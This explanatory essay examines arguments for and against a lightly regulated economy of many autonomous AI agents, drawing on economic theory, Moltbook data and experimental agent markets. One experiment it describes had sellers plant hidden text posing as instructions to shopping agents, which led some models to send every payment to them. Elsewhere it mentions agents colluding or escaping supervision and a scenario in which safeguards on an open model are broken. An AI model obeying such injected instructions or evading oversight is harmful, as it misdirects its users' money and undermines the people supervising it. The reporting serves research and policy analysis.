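# Arguments for and against a future of many autonomous AI agents

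## What a future of many autonomous AI agents would be

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions in the world, such as buying, writing code or sending messages. An agent told to find a cheaper electricity contract, for example, could compare suppliers, fill in the forms and cancel the old contract. The definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

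Some writers want a future in which very large numbers of autonomous AI agents search, bargain, work and trade with little regulation specific to them. They expect cheaper cooperation, faster progress and power spread among many people. Critics say the agents would race one another, collude, escape supervision and strengthen whoever owns the infrastructure, and that many people would be worse off. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because "many autonomous agents" can describe very different worlds.

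### Number, autonomy and ownership

People tend to conflate the number of agents, how autonomous each one is, and how many independent owners they have. Autonomy means how much an agent decides and does without a person approving each step. A bank might have ten thousand agents that draft letters, but they have almost no autonomy if a clerk has to press "send" each time. A laboratory might have only one agent but give it a lot of autonomy, letting it plan and run experiments unattended for a week.

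Ownership is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a single company runs a million agents and gives each wide discretion. The agents are numerous and autonomous, and may even compete for tasks, but the company can still change all their instructions in an afternoon. Anyone who gains control of the company, by buying it or stealing its passwords, controls all the agents. People who hope that agents will disperse power should not count this world as a success. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a version of this world called "Big AI". In that scenario, a crisis over deepfakes pushes the United States towards restricting open models (those whose files anyone may download), investors demand closed systems, and a few firms consolidate control while AI becomes the interface for daily life. The Centre presents the scenario as an aid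 to planning, not a forecast.

Owners of AI agents are hard to count because the number depends on the question being asked. A thousand households might each rent an agent from the same developer and give it different instructions. If the question is who keeps the money the agents earn, there are a thousand independent parties. But they all rely on one supplier, so their number offers little protection against a faulty update that could break every agent at once.

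### Agents with a principal and agents without one

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can be highly autonomous and still have a principal, just as a fund manager may choose every investment herself and still owe the returns to her clients. The principal owns the agent's earnings and is the obvious party to sue when things go wrong. A self-owning agent would have no principal to receive its earnings or be sued. It would hold property and make contracts for itself, keep what it earned and pay its own computing bills.

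An agent can have a legal identity without owning itself. A limited company can sue, own property and go bankrupt, but it still belongs to its shareholders. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that agents operate as "autonomous, legally identifiable business entities", with separate bodies to write the rules, carry out the tasks and judge the results. Even this design assumes that people govern the society of agents, which is some way short of self-ownership. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a blockchain foundation whose own token would coordinate the scheme, so it is useful as an example of what people propose but not as evidence that the proposal would work.

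### One dominant system, a few rivals or a vast population

A singleton is a single AI system or authority powerful enough to overrule all others. In a multipolar world, many AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. Arguments about agents that trade with one another mostly assume a multipolar world. This assumption is necessary because a singleton could end property rights and contracts at any time.

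Multipolar worlds come in two forms. In one, a handful of rival AIs compete in a roughly stable balance. Each can watch, threaten and make deals with specific rivals, so the natural tool for analysing such a world is game theory, the study of choices by parties who respond to one another. In the other, there are so many agents that no single agent's choice changes the overall outcome. Market economics and evolutionary theory fit this form better because they deal with prices, entry and exit, and selection for whatever spreads fastest. Many worlds would fall between the two, and some would be both at once, if a few firms supplied the models and computing power while millions of agents running on them traded with one another. Very capable AI may even first appear as a large population, if general capability arises from many narrower agents working together, a possibility called patchwork AGI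 (artificial general intelligence).

People might like or dislike a future in which AI is widely dispersed. The Centre for Future Generations wrote two endings to its scenario in which AI progress slows down. In one, open models keep prices low and small systems run on phones and laptops in local languages. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model, uncensored copies circulate, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and municipal governments. The two stories are the same until mid-2027, then diverge depending on how capable the next generation of agents turns out to be.

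### Where an agent economy comes from and how open it is

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts economies of AI agents along two axes, origin and permeability. People may build an agent economy on purpose, for instance to experiment safely, or it may emerge as a by-product of everyone adopting agents. Permeability is how far events in the agents' markets can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

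An agent economy designed to be sealed off from the human one would resemble a test laboratory. A designed but open one might be a marketplace where agents pay in their own currency, which people can exchange for ordinary money under supervision. An agent economy could also emerge without design and stay partly closed if people and agents found it awkward to do business with each other. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the present course leads instead to a vast agent economy that emerges by accident and is wide open. In practice, this means agents would join the existing economy.

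An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would produce nothing that people could use, so the choice is how much to insulate it. Some insulation would help keep failures from spreading. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading, and warn that a similar event among agents could spread to ordinary commerce. But no single person or institution sets the degree of insulation. It results from the separate decisions of everyone who lets an agent buy, sell or sign contracts, and a firm that walled off its own agents would lose business without making the whole economy much safer. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people should design agent markets deliberately and soon. Supporters of light regulation are content to let an open, unplanned economy develop, or at least trust it more than they trust the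 designers.

### Minimal regulation and its neighbours

Minimal regulation means general law on property, contract, fraud and violence applies to agents, with few or no rules written specifically for them. If an agent lies about the mileage of a used car, fraud law applies to the person or company it acts for, much as it would if a salesman had lied.

Minimal regulation still requires a state that works well enough to find the liable party and make it pay. Without courts or police, agents and their owners would have to enforce their own deals through reputation, deposits or force. Minimal regulation also differs from agent-specific rules, such as registration, identification, audits or limits on what agents may do, though the difference can be small. A law requiring every online seller to disclose who it is counts as general law, while the same requirement for AI sellers alone counts as agent-specific.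 IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, of 1,497 digital policy initiatives in 42 countries. The OECD found a shift from technology-neutral to technology-specific policies, with AI named more often than any other technology. A policy initiative can be a subsidy or a restriction, so the count does not measure how heavy the rules are.

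Transaction costs, one of three economic ideas that recur in the dispute, are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One traveller cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant gives way and the other pays it for the concession. The two travellers probably wouldn't bother to find each other and arrange this themselves.

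An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision, such as the noise of night deliveries for people who live along the route. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. If every patient's agent checks a clinic's booking system for a free slot ten times a second, the system slows down and no patient is seen sooner, but any agent that checked less often would lose slots to the others.

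### Moltbook and the test of an agent society

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site whose members are AI agents, shows that the number of agents can be a poor guide to their autonomy or ownership. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. A person first tells an agent to read a file of instructions. The agent then registers, and the site advises it to return every half hour to read, reply and vote.

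Within days of Moltbook's launch, the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, as it describes in *Hacking Moltbook*. The database held 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person. A simple loop could register millions more, and people could post while posing as agents. By 1 October 2026, the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified link to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame.

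Far fewer agents are active. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026) reports work with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin that counted about 185,000 active agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) gives a similar figure of 181,585 over nearly five months. Activity is even more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, whereas the top ten had written 6% during the site's viral weeks.

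*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's agents "are not fully autonomous", because their owners write files that determine what an agent believes, how it talks and which subjects it takes up. Some owners' files probably constrain their agents more than others do. Exame found 651 comments that appeared to contain leaked instructions or drafts, some of which began by noting that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* used interviews with 11 owners and surveys of 53, and found an association between the novelty of an agent's posts and its owner's values and habits, though an association in so small a group cannot establish the cause.

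Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, set a stricter test. They propose four properties that a population of agents must have before it counts as a society:

- Individualised objectives: each agent pursues its own interests or those of its user, even against other agents or the system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together fail, because all of them serve one goal.
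- Rules and governance: the agents share constraints and a way of settling disputes. Agents that roam the open internet and deal with one another ad hoc fail.
- Autonomy: the agents do most of the deciding. Trading algorithms that execute fixed strategies fail, and any society there belongs to the firms that run them.
- Scale and complexity: a large population interacts over a long time. Two agents haggling over a price fail, and so do chatbots that serve billions of people but never affect one another.

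Moltbook does well on scale and complexity, but its public record offers little evidence that its agents have individual objectives or autonomy, because outsiders cannot see their prompts. Lee and colleagues hold that no full agent society exists yet.

Their test has no condition about ownership, so a million agents owned by one company could pass it, provided each had a goal it would pursue against the others. It also excludes the simple trading algorithms that Tomašev and colleagues connect with the crash of 2010, so agents can do economic damage long before they form a society. The test does require shared rules. On Moltbook, these are set by the platform, which Meta now owns. Agents in a state that regulates them very little may therefore still be subject to detailed rules written by a private company.

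### How far firms had gone by late 2026

Official statistics mostly count AI of every kind, including agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, put the share of American firms using AI in some business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. In the Bureau's survey of 19 October to 1 November 2026, the figure was 24.2%, down from 24.6% in the previous round, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. This small dip means little, because the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% between the two rounds. The questionnaire now says "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, after a September presidential order, but nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase.

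AI use is much more common at large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Bureau's October data by firm size and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. IT-Online reports that across the OECD in 2025, the share was 52% for firms of that size and 20% for all firms with ten or more employees.

The evidence on agents in particular comes from commercial surveys. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a Deloitte survey of 501 executives. About 15% said their companies used several agents at scale and in a coordinated way, another 43% said they were expanding their use, and 42% said they were testing a small number. The growth was in low-risk, repetitive work such as customer support, IT and software development.

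Surveys appear to disagree about how much autonomy companies give AI agents. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 business leaders in 25 countries and found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions alone across several business functions. But Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, in which more than half said that their AI could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share was 59% for virtual agents and conversational AI.

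Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The 3,600 managers could count any tool that acts within defined rules, including process automation, much of which follows a fixed script and would not qualify as autonomous under Lee and colleagues' test. The managers were also reporting what they believed about their own teams, and a quarter of those whose companies had deployed AI quickly said they had lost track of what their systems were doing or were allowed to do. The 10% figure is the better guide to autonomy in the sense that matters here.

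The trend has also moved in the other direction. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among surveyed organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let them change live software based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Differences in who responded may explain part of such a steep fall in one month.

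All these figures concern work inside firms. They do not measure how often agents with different owners bargain with each other, though supporters expect many of the gains to come from such bargaining.

### The case in four premises

The argument for a lightly regulated future of many agents rests on four claims:

1. Agents produce large gains, because they do useful work and make it cheap to find partners, agree terms and enforce deals.
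2. Many agents are safer than few, because no single failure or seizure of power settles everything and other agents can contain one that goes wrong.
3. The gains spread widely, and reach people who own neither models nor data centres.
4. General law and competition can handle the harms, so that rules written for agents would cost more than they saved.

A million agents run by one company could deliver all of the large gains without contributing to safety in numbers or a wide spread of wealth, because both depend on independent owners. The claim about general law depends on whether a court can identify a party and hold it liable, which is easier when an agent has a principal than when it owns itself.

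The claims also support different conclusions. Large gains, safety in numbers and widely shared benefits are reasons to want many agents, but only the claim about general law is a reason to leave them largely alone. Someone could accept the other claims and still ask for registration or audits. If only agent-specific rules could keep ownership dispersed, supporters would have to choose between minimal regulation and the spread of power they had hoped it would bring.

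## The argument that agents would make cooperation cheap

Supporters of a future with many agents expect much of the gain to come from deals that people would welcome but never get round to making. Their economic argument has three premises:

1. Useful knowledge lies scattered among millions of people, and no central authority can gather enough of it to decide well for them.
2. People could settle many of their conflicts by bargaining, but transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth.
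3. AI agents could bring those costs close to zero.

### Scattered knowledge and missing deals

The first premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends largely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge often cannot put it into a report for a planner, and it soon goes out of date. Prices still convey some of it. When a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less.

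Noise, fumes and traffic usually have no price, so nobody learns how much they matter to the people who put up with them. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that the people who cause such problems and the people who suffer from them could agree on a price themselves. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone knew who held which right, they would keep making deals until no further deal could benefit them all. Economists later named this the Coase theorem. Coase meant it as a benchmark and stressed that real bargaining is expensive. He had already argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because hiring staff is cheaper than negotiating every task on the market.

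### How agents would cut the costs

Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity, combines ideas from Hayek and Coase into a case for AI agents. He imagines that everyone has an agent with detailed information about their preferences, which bargains for them all day. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could broadcast a price for driving a diesel lorry down their street. The delivery company's agent would compare the price with the cost of a detour, then pay or reroute the lorry. If a woman in labour needed the same road to reach the hospital, the agents would let her through free.

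Krier thinks agents could also make deals cheaper to enforce, by holding payments in escrow (where neither side can touch the money until both have met the terms) and by keeping track of who breaks promises. He speculates that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies in computing.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, goes through the costs in more detail. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies are largely information work, which software can repeat at very low extra cost. An agent also gives up no free time by negotiating, so it could start on a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep many conversations going at once.

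Agents could also make better markets practical by doing information work that people find too laborious. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, matches two groups such as job seekers and employers. Each job seeker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices, until nobody wants to apply again. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both rather have each other than a match they were given. But each side has to rank its options, and few people will rank a thousand employers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out the ranking from a paragraph about what its principal likes.

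This argument depends on the agent knowing what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbours and much else, and she may notice some of these preferences only when she sees a house that doesn't meet them. So she cannot tell the agent everything she wants, and it may misread what she does tell it. Agents should therefore be more useful for simple, frequent deals than for complicated, personal ones.

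Krier's proposal is also in some tension with the premise he takes from Hayek. Krier expects agents to turn vague wishes, such as enough quiet for a newborn's nap, into prices that machines can read. If they can, a government computer could collect those prices too, and Hayek's objection to planners would be much weaker. Supporters of bargaining could answer that people have a reason to mislead a planner who is deciding who pays. But people have the same reason to mislead one another when they bargain, and this is a bigger problem for the Coasean argument than any remaining transaction cost.

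### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory could earn an extra $100,000 by working at night, but the noise would cost each of 1,000 residents $60 in lost sleep. The residents would lose $60,000 in total, so night work would produce a net gain of $40,000. The residents have a legal right to quiet, so the factory needs their consent. This right is the entitlement, the legal starting point for bargaining.

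If it costs $50 to reach each resident, explain the offer and get a signature, bargaining costs $50,000, which is more than the $40,000 gain. The factory stays closed at night, even though some payments would have made everyone better off. If agents cut the cost to $0.50 per resident, bargaining costs $500 and leaves $39,500 to share. The table assumes that the factory pays for the bargaining and that the two sides split the gain equally.

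| Who holds the entitlement | Bargaining cost per resident | Night work | Factory's gain | Each resident's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | $50 | No | $0 | $0 |
| Residents | $0.50 | Yes | $19,750 | $19.75 |
| Factory | Either | Yes | $100,000 | –$60 |

If the factory holds the entitlement, night work goes ahead no matter how much bargaining costs. The residents could offer at most $60,000 to stop it, and the factory would refuse because night work earns it $100,000. The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, since no deal could make both sides better off, but the residents lose sleep and receive no compensation.

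Cheaper bargaining can still help people who start without the entitlement. If night work earned the factory only $40,000, the residents could pay it $50,000 to stop and still come out ahead. If bargaining cost $50 per resident, they would never organise the payment, but at $0.50 they might. They would still be paying for something that people in the next town get for free under a different law.

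Krier accepts most of this. He calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and proposes starting from existing law and changing it democratically. He also concedes that the allocation can affect the outcome as well as who pays. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash this month, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would have paid to acquire it. The problem would be worse if some people had better agents than others, so he suggests public vouchers for those who cannot afford a good agent.

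### Holding out

A deal can fail even when bargaining is free. If all 1,000 residents hold out for $110 each, the factory would have to pay $110,000 to earn $100,000, so it gives up. If 999 residents settle for $60 each, the factory has $40,060 left, and the last resident can demand almost all of it. If two residents each demand that much, the factory can't pay both and the deal fails.

The factory could call their bluff if it knew that each of them stood to lose only $60, but only each resident knows how badly she sleeps. Coase's benchmark leaves out this kind of private knowledge. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such knowledge can prevent even two people who bargain at no cost from reaching a deal that would benefit both.

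They considered one seller and one buyer. Each knows what the good is worth to them, but knows only the range in which the other's value lies. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for rules of bargaining that would meet four conditions:

- The good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each of them does best by reporting their value honestly.
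- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

They proved that no set of rules can meet all four. One way to see why is to start with a rule that gives both sides a reason to be honest, under which the buyer pays the value the seller reports and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. If the seller reports $60 and the buyer $100, the buyer pays $60 and the seller gets $100. Neither can improve their price by lying, because their own report only affects whether the trade takes place. But someone has to supply the missing $40. Charging both a fee to take part would help, but any fee they would always be willing to pay is too small, on average, to cover the gap.

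The loss is modest when only two people are bargaining. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, the best rule that needs no subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. That rule still captures about 84% of the possible gains. If all bargaining were between pairs, the theorem would be a reason to expect somewhat less from agents but would not undermine the case for them.

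Large groups do much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that when people's values are private and independent of each other, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that approval is efficient.

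To illustrate their result with the factory, suppose each resident's loss can instead be anything from $0 to $120, with an average of $60. Across 1,000 residents, the total is almost certain to be close to $60,000, so everyone knows night work is worthwhile. But a resident who would lose only $5 still has good reason to claim $120, because her claim could greatly increase what she is paid and, as one of a thousand, hardly changes the chance of a deal. The factory cannot tell her apart from a neighbour who really would lose $120. To win everyone's consent, it would have to pay each resident about $120, or $120,000 in total, so it gives up.

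Whether unanimous bargaining works depends on the largest loss a resident could suffer. If everyone knew that no resident could lose more than $90, the factory could offer each of them $90, get every signature and keep $10,000. Bargaining breaks down when some residents might lose more than the $100 per head that the factory stands to gain. Agents should therefore do well at negotiating over small nuisances that affect everyone in much the same way. They will have more trouble when a few people might suffer badly and nobody can tell who they are.

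Real neighbours know something about each other. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allowed for this by assuming that people know a lot about those near them and little about those far away. They found that this knowledge barely improves the result under anonymous rules, where the outcome depends on what people report and not on who they are. As the group grows, the decision stops depending on what its members want, and either almost nothing changes or the group forces the change on some of them.

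Lehrer and Neeman give American oil fields as a real example. When several landowners sit above one field, each has a reason to pump fast before the others drain it, but running the field as a single unit would leave them all with more. Owners broadly agreed on this. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint operation. The landowners had far more money at stake than people kept awake by a factory and could afford lawyers, so the time and expense of negotiating are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

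Agents might avoid the requirement of anonymity. In theory, rules that use what each person knows about each other person can give people a reason to be honest, even in a large group. Lehrer and Neeman doubted such rules were practical, because someone would have to keep track of every person's position relative to every other. Software could easily track the 499,500 pairs among a thousand residents, though a clerk could not. Lehrer and Neeman also doubted that the rules' designer could find out what each resident really believes about each of the others, and faster computers would not solve that problem.

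### Bargaining clubs and self-assessed taxes

Krier anticipates holdouts and proposes two remedies, one of which is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it price. If the buyer agrees, all the members receive the same payment. Krier argues that members would be honest, because a member who asked for more could lose the sale without increasing her own payment.

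Suppose the residents near the factory form such a club and all tell the truth. If every member has to accept the price, the member with the largest loss determines it. Among 1,000 people with losses spread evenly between $0 and $120, the largest loss will be close to $120, so the factory would have to pay nearly $120,000 and refuses the deal. Members near the top of the range also have a reason to exaggerate, because the losses they report do affect the price.

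The club could instead accept a price that most members like. At $80 each, two-thirds of the residents are better off and the factory keeps $20,000. The other third lose, by up to $40 each compared with the factory staying closed at night, and Lehrer and Neeman would call this coercion.

People might accept that risk if they joined the club before they knew which projects would come along, much as they buy insurance. Over many projects, most of them would probably gain. But a night nurse who sleeps by day, or a light sleeper, can guess in advance that they will do worse than average. Those who expect to lose most would stay out, and as long as the factory also needs their consent, they can hold out individually.

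Krier's other remedy is a tax on what people claim, based on an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger. Anyone who puts a high price on her quiet must regularly pay a percentage of that price. Suppose the tax is 10%, and there is a 30% chance that the deal goes through and pays each resident what she claimed. Adding a dollar to her claim costs a resident 10 cents and earns her 30 cents on average, so she exaggerates. If the tax is 40%, she loses 10 cents on average for every dollar she claims, so she claims too little, and if the deal goes through she receives less than her quiet was worth to her. A tax can work better in a small group, because an inflated claim also makes the deal noticeably less likely, but that effect nearly disappears among 1,000 people.

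The tax would also have to be compulsory, since the people most inclined to hold out would be the first to refuse to pay it. Krier would make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for the resulting losses, such as higher rents and longer commutes when a neighbourhood blocks new housing. Under that rule, residents who refused night work might owe money to customers who pay more for the factory's goods, which would weaken the residents' original right to quiet. The customers, too, would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

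Clubs and taxes therefore avoid the impossibility results only by giving up unanimous consent. That may still be worthwhile, because a planning board that approves night work today may pay the neighbours nothing, and even residents who lose $120 are better off with $80 than with nothing. But someone then has to decide which majorities can bind which minorities, and Krier leaves it to the state to define basic rights. The argument for agents then supports majority rule with compensation, which is a more modest outcome than people settling their conflicts by voluntary deals.

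Agents could also address the cause of the problem by helping people prove what only they know. A resident's agent might use sleep or medical records to prove how badly noise affects her, perhaps with cryptography that keeps the records themselves private. Residents with large losses would want to supply the proof, and the factory's owner could reasonably assume that anyone who withheld it had a small loss. This works only for harms that leave a record, so it couldn't verify how much a resident minds losing quiet evenings in the garden.

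### When effort carries information

A commenter on Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, objected that some transaction costs are useful because spending time or money on something can show what a person really wants or is able to do. The commenter's example was job applications, which AI has made trivial to produce in bulk.

Suppose a tailored application takes three hours. Someone with thirty hours to spare can send ten, and she will choose jobs that she wants and has some chance of getting. An employer who receives one can tell, before reading it, that she wants the job and has some chance of getting it. Once an agent can write the application in seconds, she may as well send a thousand. The other candidates do the same, since anyone who held back would only hurt her own chances. Employers then have far more to read, and they can no longer tell from receiving an application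 that the candidate is interested.

Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and treat it as an externality, because the applicant saves time while employers have to do more screening. They also cite evidence that algorithmic help with writing applications raises a job seeker's chances of being hired. A candidate gains when she has help that her rivals lack, but much of that gain is her rivals' loss and disappears once everyone has the same help. Employers can use agents to read applications and interview candidates, which makes the extra applications easier to handle but doesn't restore the lost information about who wants the job most.

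Platforms can deliberately restore barriers. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to charge for each post or limit how many actions a user can take. They cite Cloudflare, a web traffic company that lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. A fee is less wasteful than three hours of form-filling because someone receives the money. But it is a less reliable signal when incomes differ, since a $5 charge deters a student more than a surgeon.

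Effort also matters to the holdout problem. A resident who gives up an evening to object to noise at a public hearing shows that it really bothers her. If her agent can file the objection without any effort from her, the agents of 999 neighbours can do the same, even for those the noise doesn't bother. Easier communication helps people strike deals but also makes their claims less believable, and in large groups the second effect could outweigh the first.

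Sellers can also create friction. Many economists expected the internet to bring the prices of similar goods closer together by making them easy to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that this mostly did not happen, and that firms may respond to capable shopping agents by obscuring their prices in more elaborate ways. According to another comment on the Cosmos Institute page, bargaining with every customer uses up a supplier's computing power and messages, so many suppliers may decline to haggle.

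### Agents in experimental markets

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents trade when they can communicate with very little effort. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and got value only if the purchase included all of them. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items and measured consumer welfare as the total value customers received minus the total price they paid.

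When the search tool gave each shopping agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With ordinary keyword search they did worse, though the commercial models still beat the simple strategies of choosing at random among businesses with the right items and choosing the cheapest of them without checking the extras. Finding a partner is one of the transaction costs that agents are expected to reduce, but in the first setup the experimenters had already done it for them.

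When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better.

The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which typically gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt customers when the offers are equally good, but in a lasting market businesses would learn to spend on speed instead of on food or workmanship. A platform could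 probably fix much of this by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, since several leading models showed little preference for the business listed first in search results.

Some businesses in the experiment cheated, using invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden text that posed as instructions to the shopping agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the customers were synthetic, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. The differences between models matter more for the Coasean argument, because a customer's gains depended heavily on which agent they used.

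Newer models have trouble with a simpler market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most current agents, to repeat a classic experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good in a double auction, the format that most stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spaced from $0.75 to $3.25. Standard theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00, for a total gain of $7.50. Smith's human traders got close to that price within five rounds without knowing each other's limits.

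Struski and colleagues ran each model ten times. In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gain that traders realised, and price spread is how far prices were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency | Price spread, first to fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 20.1 to 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 24.7 to 28.1 |
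| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 27.6 to 11.7 |
| Smith's human traders | 5–7 | – | 11.8 to 3.5 |

The larger GPT model did worst because its agents would not close a deal. They improved their offers one cent at a time, waiting for the other side to concede the rest, until the round ended. Economists usually assume in their bargaining models that people settle partly because their time is valuable, and Shahidi and colleagues count an agent's patience as an advantage. In this market, up to 64% of the gain went unclaimed because the agents were so patient.

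The agents might have completed more trades if rounds had lasted longer than 300 turns. Struski and colleagues reply that a market that settles slowly is inefficient until it does. They also warn against concluding that smaller models trade better, since they did not design the experiment to test size. Telling the agents what they lose by missing a trade might change the result considerably. These figures don't establish a limit on what agents can do, but they do count against the assumption that capable agents will reach efficient deals once bargaining takes little effort.

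Barter is harder still, because both sides have to want what the other has. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each agent one good and a wish for another, and let it take one action per round. Small groups did well, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Eight agents form 28 pairs and twelve form 66, so the search gets harder much faster than the group grows. A central planner that could see everything helped slightly, as did letting agents issue IOUs. The IOUs never became money, even when the agents said that a common currency would be sensible.

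When Rohit and Imas supplied money and an exchange, every agent achieved its goal. However, prices were fixed in the eight-agent run, so the agents didn't have to discover them through trading. The experiment was also small and informal, and was published as a blog post. Still, it suggests that agents need shared institutions before easy communication helps them much. This is compatible with minimal regulation, because private companies can run exchanges and payment systems, but it counts against the hope that good institutions will emerge just from agents talking to each other.

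Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern when agents matched workers with employers, or children with schools and nurseries. Central procedures such as deferred acceptance generally produced better and more stable matches than free negotiation. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects do, even under a variant of deferred acceptance in which lying can lead to a better match.

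Such habitual honesty would weaken the impossibility results, which assume that people misreport whenever it benefits them. A factory could strike a deal with 1,000 residents' agents if the agents reported the residents' real losses. But each resident would get more money if her agent exaggerated, and she could tell it to do so or switch to a provider whose agents already did. Krier expects competition to reward the agents that serve their users most loyally, and a loyal agent negotiating compensation would ask for $120.

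## The argument that many agents are safer than one

Even if agents made cooperation only slightly easier, some people would still want many of them because they fear a singleton, which could impose its goals on everyone. If those goals were bad, nobody could overrule it, whereas a bad system in a multipolar world would at least have rivals.

Duettmann makes this case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay for the Foresight Institute, which funds projects meant to make such a world secure. She claims only that the multipolar option deserves more attention than it gets. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann go further in their book *Gaming the Future*. One of its chapters, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, argues for bringing AIs into the existing system of trade, law and rival institutions instead of building one AI to run everything. The case has five parts:

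- No single point of failure: an accident, theft or blackmail attempt at one organisation does not decide everyone's future.
- No permanent imposition of values: no single group can fix its own beliefs in place for good.
- Repeated correction: if the first very capable AI has bad goals, people can learn from it and build a better second and third.
- Less reason to strike first: countries that do not expect a rival to take over the world have less cause to attack it.
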